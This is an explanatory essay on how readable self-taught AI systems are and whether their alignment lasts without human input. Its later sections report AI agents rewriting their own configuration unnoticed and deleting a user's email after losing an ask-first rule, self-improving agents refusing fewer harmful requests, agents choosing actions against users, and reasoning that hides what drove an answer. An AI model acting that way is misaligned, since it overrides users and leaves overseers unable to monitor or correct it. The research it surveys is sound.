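The amount of human data needed depends on how much behaviour the reward leaves undetermined. In driving, the reward already rules out most bad behaviour, so half an hour of examples helped a lot in choosing among the remaining behaviours. In Diplomacy with negotiation, the rules don't determine what any word means, and Cicero learned from millions of messages.

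## Reading the language, concepts and results of a self-taught system

Cicero's messages stayed readable because it learned to write from people, and no reward later changed how it wrote. When a reward does shape a system's words, they can quickly lose their ordinary meaning. A network's internal concepts and results can also be hard to read, for other reasons.

### Language drift

Language drift is the gradual loss of ordinary meaning or grammar when training rewards a system's language only for task success. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from earlier experiments. A system may drop grammar it doesn't need ("is cat?" for "is it a cat?") or give words new meanings ("an old teaching" for "an old man"). Its actions may also stop matching its words, as when it agrees to one trade and then carries out another.

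The "old teaching" comes from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), which uses a translation game to measure drift. One network translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both were first trained on human translations of talks, so the messages between them started out as English. They were then trained together on image captions that people had written in all three languages. The first network's reward was the log of the probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The second network was trained to raise the same probability, and nothing in this training scored the English itself.

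The researchers could still compare each message with the human English caption. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the words and phrases it shares with a human one. They tried adding a reward for fluent English, a reward for matching the picture, or both. The ranges below cover four versions of the fluency reward, each based on different English text.

| Training | English score | German score |
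|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, German reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| German and images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| German and fluency | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
| German, fluency and images | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |

When the networks were rewarded only for the German, the German improved by 8 points and the English fell by 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then kept repeating the last word. The second network turned this into good German about an older man in a black shirt. One pair of networks used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of 35 captions about children, although nothing in their training data connected the two words.

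The full reward for a message $m$ shows why fluency alone can't prevent this:

$$R(m) = \log p_B(G \mid m) \;+\; \beta_1 \log p_{LM}(m) \;+\; \beta_2 \log p_I(\text{image} \mid m)$$

The first term is the second network's confidence in the correct German $G$. The second term is the message's probability under a language model. It doesn't depend on the French sentence or the picture, so a fluent sentence about democracy gets the same fluency reward even if the picture shows elephants. Of these two terms, only the first ties the message to its subject, and any code the second network has learned can satisfy it. The third term comes from a model trained on pictures with human captions, so it connects words to things the way people do.

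The types of word that the network kept fit this explanation. When the human English contained an article or a similar small word, the network trained on German alone used the same word 57% of the time, and the fluency reward raised this to 72%. The rate for nouns hardly changed (38% to 39%), and the rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding images raised the rate to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives. In the example above, the fluent version left out the word "black" when describing the man's jacket, and the version with images included it.

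Most of the recovery came from the fluency reward, which restored 9 to 13 of the 15 lost points of English. Images added only 1 or 2 more, and did little without the fluency reward. Lee and colleagues found the extra gain from images statistically significant, but they compared sentences from a single run of each method. Across three runs, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs.

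Making the English readable did not reduce performance in this game. The German scores were higher with the added rewards than without them, perhaps because the rewards kept the two networks from developing a clumsy code.

Both rewards need extra human data. Lu and colleagues tried to preserve the English without any, using a procedure called seeded iterated learning:

1. The software copies the current first network, and the copy practises the game for a short time.
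2. The copy, which has begun to drift, writes English messages for many French sentences.
3. The original network learns to imitate those messages, but only for a limited number of steps.
4. The second network adapts to the result, and the cycle starts again.

Seeded iterated learning draws on research into how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. Regular patterns are easier to learn than one-off inventions, so a short period of imitation should mostly pass on the regular ones. In Lu and colleagues' version of the game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. Mixing human translations into the training instead protected the English slightly better at one weighting, but the German score ended up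 3.6 points lower.

This shows that a language can stay readable without fresh human examples of it. None of the later training data contained human English, although people had written the French and German captions, so the system wasn't learning only from its own output. The protection lasted only while the procedure ran. When the researchers switched it off partway through, the English score dropped sharply, even though the network had already spent thousands of steps writing good English.

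### Reasoning in words

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, the working is not scored directly, just like the English in the translation game.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. The company took a model that had learned from human text and trained it further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese.

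For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers began with thousands of readable examples and added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

If the target language were English, 200 words of reasoning with 20 in Chinese would earn a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek reported that using this reward slightly reduced performance. In a later test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent, with no clear decline in mathematics performance and a slight decline in programming.

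Yihao Li and colleagues found a larger drop in performance in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025). Forcing a bilingual model to reason in a single language lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues blocked language mixing in a model that already relied on it, whereas DeepSeek's reward acted during training, so the model had time to learn other ways to reach the answer.

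The language-consistency reward has the same weakness as the fluency reward, because it counts English words without checking what they mean. A model that used "punk" to mean "child" would still get the full reward. OpenAI's o3 model has already done something similar. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that o3's reasoning kept using ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" in ways that were often hard to interpret.

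Researchers disagree about how common unreadable reasoning is. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning often made their reasoning illegible, except in Anthropic's Claude models, though the final answers were still readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The leading models they tested scored highly on both. The two studies used different models, questions and scales, so both findings could be right. It seems that training on answers alone often makes reasoning unreadable, and that developers can largely avoid this.

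It is also unclear whether the strange passages help models reach correct answers. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the passages do help. But when Jose sampled several attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were just as likely to be correct as the others. Some of the odd text may be a harmless leftover that training put no pressure on the models to remove.

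Readable reasoning can still leave out what matters. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. They then looked at the cases in which the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A supervisor could have followed every sentence of the reasoning and still not known where the answer came from. (All of these measurements are of models from 2025, which current ones have long overtaken, so the percentages may no longer hold.)

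### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero produces no written account of what it has learned, so researchers have to look inside the network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether simple formulas could estimate familiar chess concepts, such as material balance or king safety, from the network's internal activity. The formulas worked for many concepts, even though AlphaZero was trained without any human games.

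Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't already have, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, so that a position can have more or less of it. The search went roughly like this:

1. The researchers took positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another, and found a direction that separated the preferred lines from the rejected ones.
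2. To test for novelty, they described each direction using patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games and then using patterns from human games. They kept those that the AlphaZero patterns described better.
3. To test for teachability, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't have the concept and trained it on a few example positions. They kept the concept if this student then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.

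They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four top grandmasters. Each first tried a set of puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to more puzzles, and finally tried a new set. All four did better on the last set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The grandmaster who improved most had solved none of the first set.

This is very good evidence that a self-taught system can hold knowledge that experts lack but can learn, but weaker evidence of how much each player learned. Each player tried only about a dozen puzzles at each stage, so the smallest improvement amounts to about one extra puzzle solved. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

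The teachability test also limits what the experiment can show about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole. It removed most of the candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw them, and some of those may have been real but too hard to teach from a few examples. The grandmasters learned the concepts by looking at good moves and working out what they had in common, without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues interpret the results as suggesting that AlphaZero often uses considerations chess players know well but weighs them differently, and is quicker to set aside general rules when a position calls for it.

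### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

AlphaZero's grasp of king safety gives some hope that any capable mind studying the same world will develop similar concepts. If so, people should be able to partly understand an unfamiliar AI system even if it never learned from them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, argued that large models should converge in this way because pictures and text both come from one underlying reality.

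They tested this by checking whether two models agree about which things are alike. Suppose model A sees $n$ pictures and model B reads their captions. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ be the $k$ items that each model places closest to it. Their agreement is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

This equals 1 if the two models' neighbours are always the same, and about $k/n$ if they are random. Better language models agreed more with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was about 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. With about a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

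Later evidence is also mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate one text model's internal representations into another's without any examples of matching pairs, which would be impossible if the two had nothing in common. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some measures of similarity rise just because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, the evidence that models converge in their overall structure largely disappeared, but the evidence that models place the same items close together remained.

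The argument for convergence depends on minds studying the same reality, so it has a more basic gap for a system trained in a simulator, whose reality may differ from ours. If boxes in a simulated warehouse can never tip over, a robot trained there has no reason to form a concept of balance. AlphaZero and human players share concepts because they play the same game. How much a system like the planned superlearner would have in common with people would depend on how closely its simulator matched the world. Grounding the simulator would therefore give the system more in common with people, as well as improving its performance.

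Sharing a world doesn't guarantee a shared language, either. Even if a self-taught system divides up the world the way people do, they may still need to translate its words. The two copies of DORA learned the same game with the same algorithm and still couldn't cooperate. Lu and colleagues saw something similar in a small game in which one network describes an object and another reconstructs it from the description. The objects had five properties with five possible values each. Networks that invented their own code reconstructed the objects nearly as well as networks that started with the researchers' language, but their words almost never matched that language, and they used the same word for several different values.

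### Two networks for the same picture

A comparison based on the pictures that visitors bred on Picbreeder suggests that evolution does not produce especially tangled networks, even though nobody plans their structure.

Each Picbreeder image comes from a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley trained new networks of the same design to reproduce pictures that visitors had bred, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They used gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which makes many small corrections to reduce the error. The new networks produced essentially the same pictures as the bred ones but differed from them internally.

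The researchers saw the difference when they varied one connection at a time. In the bred skull network, one connection opened and closed the mouth, and another made an eye wink. In the trained copy, changing a connection distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to the parts of a skull. The bred network had in effect learned that a skull has a mouth and two matching eyes, while the trained one contained many unrelated fragments that happened to add up to the right picture.

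This clearly counts against assuming that evolved networks are unreadable, but it doesn't show that evolution makes networks readable in general. Picbreeder networks begin very small and grow slowly, nobody was aiming for a skull when breeding its ancestors, and a person chose the parents in every generation. Any of these could explain the tidy structure. The choice of parents is a form of grounding, since people probably prefer pictures whose parts make sense and change together. There is also some evidence that the lack of a target matters. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley reported in 2011 that when they set Picbreeder images as goals for the same evolutionary algorithm, it mostly failed to find them again.

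The networks in this comparison are also tiny, and the paper presents the idea that its findings extend to large models as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, we can infer very little about a model's internal structure from a high score on a task.

### Evolved programs in ordinary code

Another way to make results readable is to evolve them in a form people already know how to read. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolves short programs. A language model writes new versions of the best programs so far, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the better ones are added to the pool.

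One of FunSearch's tasks was to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible as the items arrive. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch found a better rule, and the researchers could see from its code how it works. It uses the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise picks a bin with more room to spare. This avoids leaving small gaps that are unlikely to be filled. On a pure mathematics problem, a researcher noticed from the code that a program treated several groups of coordinates in the same way. Searching only for solutions with that symmetry then led to a better result. Readable code therefore helped people both trust the system's discovery and improve on it.

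AlphaEvolve, a more powerful successor from 2025, can evolve much longer programs. One of its programs schedules jobs in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had a rare choice between an evolved program and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for the same job. It chose the program partly because engineers can read the code, debug it and predict what it will do.

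These programs are readable mainly because the language model that writes them learned from code written by people. The search can find new ideas, but it has to express them in familiar terms. The result of a readable program can still be hard to understand. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. People can check that the new method works, but it is a long table of coefficients that doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

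### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far larger example of a result that people could check before they could understand it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers stray from their expected frequency about as little as possible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the statement and proof were correct.

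The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came without a paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then said he had been joking and the real figure was 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

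Unlike AlphaZero, which taught itself, Claude learned from human text, and Alpöge guided it through much of the work, so the proof's concepts are mostly human ones. The proof starts from an older method by Sergei Stepanov for a simpler version of the problem, as Fukui (2026) notes in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It was therefore unreadable because of its length and the breadth of knowledge it required. This case doesn't test the further difficulty of reading work by an intelligence with unfamiliar concepts.

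Most of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a new version in two editions. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable one 300,000, and that the compact edition passed all its checks. Fukui counts 112,827 lines in the compact edition, including blank lines and comments, which is about 1/150 of the original. At thirty seconds a line, reading the original would take about 72 years of full-time work, and the compact edition about six months. The readable edition is longer because a proof can also be too compressed to follow.

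In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) investigated how the proof became so much shorter by comparing a tidied version of the original with a version based on Sernau's readable edition. Deleting every definition and lemma that the main theorems didn't depend on would have removed only 2.8% of the tidied version's lines. The shorter proof shares just 47 of its 26,018 definitions and lemmas with the tidied version, and nine of those were fixed in advance as part of the task. It is therefore a new text rather than a summary of the original. It has about 33 times fewer definitions and lemmas, but their average length hardly changed, at about 13.5 lines.

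This suggests that the length of a first machine-made proof is a poor guide to how hard the theorem is to explain. It also suggests that other results of AI systems could be made more readable by having a system rewrite them for people, then checking the new version as strictly as the old one. Proofs suit this unusually well because a checker can confirm that the rewrite still proves the same statement, while there is no such check for a rewritten account of why a robot waits in aisle 6.

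### Use before understanding

Some uses of a theorem require only that it is true. In 1976, Gary Miller described a test for whether a number $n$ is prime that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, and Alpöge's proof covers the cases it needs. A programmer can therefore rely on the test without knowing anything about the proof. Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to run the test with every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$, which is about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. Mathematicians already had other ways to be certain that a number is prime, so the practical gain is small, but since November this test has no longer depended on an unproved hypothesis.

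AI systems can apparently use the ideas in the Riemann proof before people understand them. Yap (2026, *A new proof of Merel's uniform boundedness theorem*) asked GPT-6.2 Astra to take the Riemann proof as inspiration for a new proof of a theorem about elliptic curves. After a few prompts, the model produced a relatively elementary proof of a more general theorem. Yap and other experts had failed several times to get such a proof from language models without that starting point. Yap then worked through the argument with the model and wrote the paper sentence by sentence.

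The borrowed idea seems to have been fairly vague: a particular kind of elliptic curve and how it behaves at certain primes. Yap notes that a much older proof by Noam Elkies contains a related idea and might also have worked. So the example shows that a hint from a result nobody fully understands can be useful, but not that the model applied the deeper parts of that result's proof. It also shows that an AI system's output can be short enough for one person to absorb.

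Mathematicians have also extended the Riemann proof. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Baiying Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released proofs of a version that covers a much wider family of functions.

Understanding is moving more slowly, though faster than some expected. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages by the following day. The guide still depended on thirteen hypotheses it stated but didn't prove. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) followed at the end of November. It is about 700 pages long and cites only existing mathematical literature, and none of the Lean code. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic helped to draft and check it.

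Liu's outline makes the main idea fairly accessible. The proof estimates the size of one large mathematical object in two ways, and combining the estimates gives

$$D(A - 3L) \;\le\; n(A - m\mathcal{R} + L) + 2DI_0$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ measures, up to scale, how far a weighted count of primes up to $x$ exceeds its expected value. $D$ and $n$ are the dimensions of two spaces, with $n$ at most $D$ and very close to it. $A$ is a common scale, $L$ and $I_0$ are error terms, and $m$ is the length of a chain of steps in the construction, about $\sqrt{x}$. Since $(n-D)(A+L)$ can't be positive, rearranging leaves

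$$m\mathcal{R} \;\le\; \frac{D}{n}\,(4L + 2I_0)$$

If the error terms are small enough, the excess of primes can shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{x}$, and a counterexample to the hypothesis would require a larger excess. Most of the 700 pages go into justifying the two estimates and controlling the errors. A reader can follow this outline in a few minutes without being able to judge whether any of those pages is right, so there are several levels of understanding between knowing that the theorem is true and fully mastering the proof.

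An AI proof is easier to absorb when it builds on what experts already know, as an earlier result shows. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis with many of the same consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked it within two weeks. The proof introduced no new concepts and relied partly on techniques that two of those experts had pioneered.

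A readable proof can still be wrong. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by hand, also appeared, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

In November, Fukui judged that mathematicians had not yet read, absorbed and accepted Alpöge's proof. Takamatsu and colleagues quote the notes to Sernau's version: "No mathematician has read it through". According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Many people are willing to try. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians came to the number theorist's talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

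## Whether alignment lasts without fresh human input

Working out what a system has learned takes time, and a system that keeps learning may have changed before anyone finishes. Its behavior can also change, so a safety test done today doesn't show how the system will behave after another hundred rounds of training itself without human correction.

### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension in open-ended search: the more a search can surprise its designers, the less they can predict what it will produce. The designers choose only the incentives and starting conditions, roughly as someone regulating an economy does, rather than specifying what the product should do as engineers ordinarily would. Small differences at the start can grow over a long run because the agents adapt to one another and each discovery affects which ones come next.

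The agents may also end up with goals that differ from the incentives that shaped them. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction and gave people hunger, which served both while food was scarce. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. An agent's goals could similarly work well in the simulator and cause harm elsewhere. Ecoffet and colleagues don't think every such difference is bad, since much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, depends on their ability to care about more than reproduction. But an agent with a similar ability can also set aside incentives that people added for safety.

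Biology offers mixed evidence about whether people can control living systems. Breeders have made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but attempts to steer whole ecosystems have often gone wrong. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did serious damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. The breeders kept choosing which foxes could mate, so their success is evidence that continued human input works, rather than that a good start is enough.

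Ecoffet and colleagues mostly propose experiments on systems too weak to be dangerous. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies produce similar agents, tests on one are informative about the others. Ruling out rare disasters would take many copies, though. If 20 copies are all harmless, the true rate of harmful outcomes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. In another experiment, a search would try to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. They also suggest guiding the search with a learned model of people's preferences, because asking people about every candidate would cost too much.

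### Values that change during the search

Developers can test a system with a fixed task against the goal they gave it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that this doesn't work for an open-ended system, because its values come partly from the search itself and can change as the search goes on. A safety check can therefore expire. In their notation, this happens if there are times $t < t' < t^*$ such that

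$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t, A_{t'})] \le \epsilon \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t, A_{t^*})] > \epsilon$$

Here $M_t$ is what an observer has learned by time $t$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ measures how badly an output $A$ fits human values according to that observer, and $\epsilon$ is the largest misfit the observer will tolerate. The earlier output is within this limit, but the later one exceeds it.

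Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness implies some unpredictability, because it requires that there is always a later output that is harder to predict. That unpredictability needn't be harmful, since a program that invented new chess openings forever could surprise every grandmaster without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their failure condition doesn't follow from novelty and learnability, so it describes how a check can stop working without showing that it must.

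The practical examples involve OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. One OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Another had an instruction to ask before acting but lost it when the software condensed its working memory. The agent then began deleting its user's email. Both changes were in the text the model reads, so an agent's behavior can drift without retraining.

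Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two necessarily worsens the third. They don't prove this, and a better checking tool might improve all three. The claim is more convincing when the capacity for checking is fixed. If reviewers can examine 50 designs a day and the system produces 500, it has to slow down, keep to designs similar enough for a sample to represent them, or leave 90% unchecked. Their suggested remedies include limiting how complex or novel each output may be, and using overseers that evolve alongside the system. An evolving overseer could also drift, so somebody would have to check it.

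In *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) expects lifelong learning to weaken whatever good behaviour an agent starts with. On this view, the best we can hope for is behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. The argument rests on that analogy, not on experiments. But people and animals are corrected throughout their lives, so the analogy gives little reason to expect even this much from a system that nobody corrects.

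### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim to prove that decline is unavoidable. They argue that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, be completely isolated from human input and stay safe, all at once. They call this the self-evolution trilemma. Their argument has five steps:

1. Safety is closeness to an ideal. A target distribution $\pi^*$ gives the probability with which a perfectly safe system would produce each possible text, and $P_t$ is what the actual system does in round $t$. The gap between them is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t)$.
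2. In an isolated system, each new state $\Theta_{t+1}$ depends only on the state before it. Information about the target therefore can't grow: $I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$.
3. In each round, the agents produce $N$ samples and retrain on them. A behaviour $A$ is missing from all of them with probability $(1 - P_t(A))^N$.
4. If neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in the samples, it becomes less likely: $\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)] \le (1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N$, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1 and $r_N$ is a remainder.
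5. Rare safe behaviours therefore fade. Either unsafe behaviour replaces them or the system settles into a few safe habits, and the gap grows in both cases.

The formula in the third step gives a behaviour with probability $1/N$ about a 37% chance of being missing from the sample, the same as for the rare event in the order log. Model collapse begins with this kind of loss, and here it affects the model's conduct.

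The second step is correct but proves less than it seems to, because information that can't increase may still stay constant. Information about the target is also different from good conduct. Suppose the custom in a warehouse is equally likely to be keeping left or keeping right. Robots that always keep to the correct side and robots that always keep to the wrong side carry the same information about the custom, exactly one bit. Conduct could therefore become much better or much worse while the information stayed constant. But isolation does prevent the robots from learning about changes, such as the staff switching sides next year.

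The third step applies to bad habits as well as good ones. If a learner copies the frequencies in its samples exactly, a behaviour with probability $1/N$ keeps that probability on average, but once it disappears it can't return. It has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A rare harmful behaviour would disappear as fast as a good one, so sampling alone could make a mostly safe system safer.

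The KL divergence can also misrepresent harm. Suppose an ideal system would use 20 safe replies equally often. One system uses a single safe reply 81% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, so it is monotonous but never harmful. Another behaves ideally 90% of the time and does something harmful the other 10%. Their divergences from the ideal are about 1.39 and 0.11, so by this measure the harmless system is about 13 times worse.

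The decay comes from the fourth step, which Wang and colleagues assume rather than prove. The assumption is plausible for behaviour unrelated to the training data. A loop that practises only mathematics may never include a dangerous request to refuse, however large $N$ is. But neural networks generalise. If giving honest answers about one subject helps to preserve honesty about others, nearly every round will include some training that preserves honesty, and the assumption doesn't apply. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and the answer may differ between training methods. In their corollary, Wang and colleagues conclude only that isolated self-evolution "typically moves toward the degradation of the safety distribution", which is a much weaker claim than impossibility.

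### Two closed systems

Wang and colleagues tested their prediction on two systems built from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. In one, a questioner wrote problems, a solver learned from them by reinforcement learning, and the solver's results were used to update the questioner. In the other, agents discussed set topics and saved summaries of what they heard to memory. Each system ran for 20 rounds, and the researchers tracked its responses to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and to 50 harmful requests made using an automated method of getting past refusals.

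In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The attacks also succeeded more often, and truthfulness fell. The memory system lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the summaries passed on the agents' mistakes.

The results agree with the prediction but don't show that isolation was the cause, because there was no comparison system that went through the same rounds with human input. A starting score of 3.6 also means that the attacks were already working well, so the experiment shows a vulnerable model getting worse, not a safe one becoming unsafe. With 50 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, which makes the steady trend more convincing than the result of any single round. The theory also fits the first system poorly, since it describes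 agents that imitate their own samples, while reinforcement learning favours the samples that earn the most reward. (That system follows Dr. Zero, a design for agents that search for information. If it kept its search tool, it wasn't fully isolated.)

### Moltbook

Wang and colleagues also use examples from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans, and some joined in hostile talk about humanity. One proposed a compact symbolic language for machines, and others offered improvements. Wang and colleagues treat the forum as a closed society and these episodes as the decay their theory predicts.

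But people were involved in Moltbook at every level. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on the forum, points out that owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules in configuration files. A harmful post may therefore just reflect what the agent's owner asked for. A security flaw also let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people operated the 1.5 million registered agents.

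Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. The software wakes each agent at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at a fairly steady rhythm. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human prompting. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, since a person can schedule posts and a technical fault can disrupt an agent's rhythm. But the irregular agents were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, which is consistent with people operating them.

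*Mind Viruses* (2026) examined an apparent case of ideas spreading between agents, in which a message asked its readers to keep reposting it. Seven bots that posted in sync produced the great majority of the copies. Some other agents also reposted it, but there was no sign that it spread further from them, and it died out when the bots stopped.

Moltbook is therefore very weak evidence about isolated systems. Even without the human involvement, it would be a poor test of the theorem, because the theorem concerns models that retrain on their own output. Reading a forum changes an agent's input but doesn't retrain the model.

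### Measured changes in self-improving agents

Comparisons of agents with and without self-improvement are more informative. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which one model sets and solves its own programming puzzles. All of them did worse on safety tests than the models they started from, and in a 200-step run checked every ten steps, safety scores fell gradually. Absolute Zero is close to a closed loop, so this result supports Wang and colleagues' prediction.

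However, Shao and colleagues also found that a coding agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code, even though it received plenty of outside material and its model never changed. The agent worked on a collection of real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that helped, and its refusals fell when it was given those notes.

Agents can learn bad lessons even from accurate records. If refunds have always led to good ratings, a customer service agent may start offering refunds that nobody requested. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of this kind, set in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action with the best record even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. The histories were designed to mislead, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

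*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with agents that couldn't. All worked as assistants to a fictional person with 89 files of records. They received feedback on whether they completed a task but not on whether they did so safely. One agent wrote a tool that left private details visible unless the user asked it to hide them. In the headline result, the self-changing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests that showed this difference. Their count of all 3,435 attempts by each kind of agent is fairer, though it may still exaggerate the gap because the search kept revising tasks to widen it.

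*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found no average decline in safety after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming with automatically checked answers, but models that learned by copying worked solutions became much more harmful. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used tasks in which an agent could get more reward by breaking a rule. It compared training on the task reward alone with training that also subtracts a fixed penalty whenever an automatic check detects a violation.

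| Study | What changed the agent | Measure | Without → with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Its own notes on software repair | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% → 54.4% |
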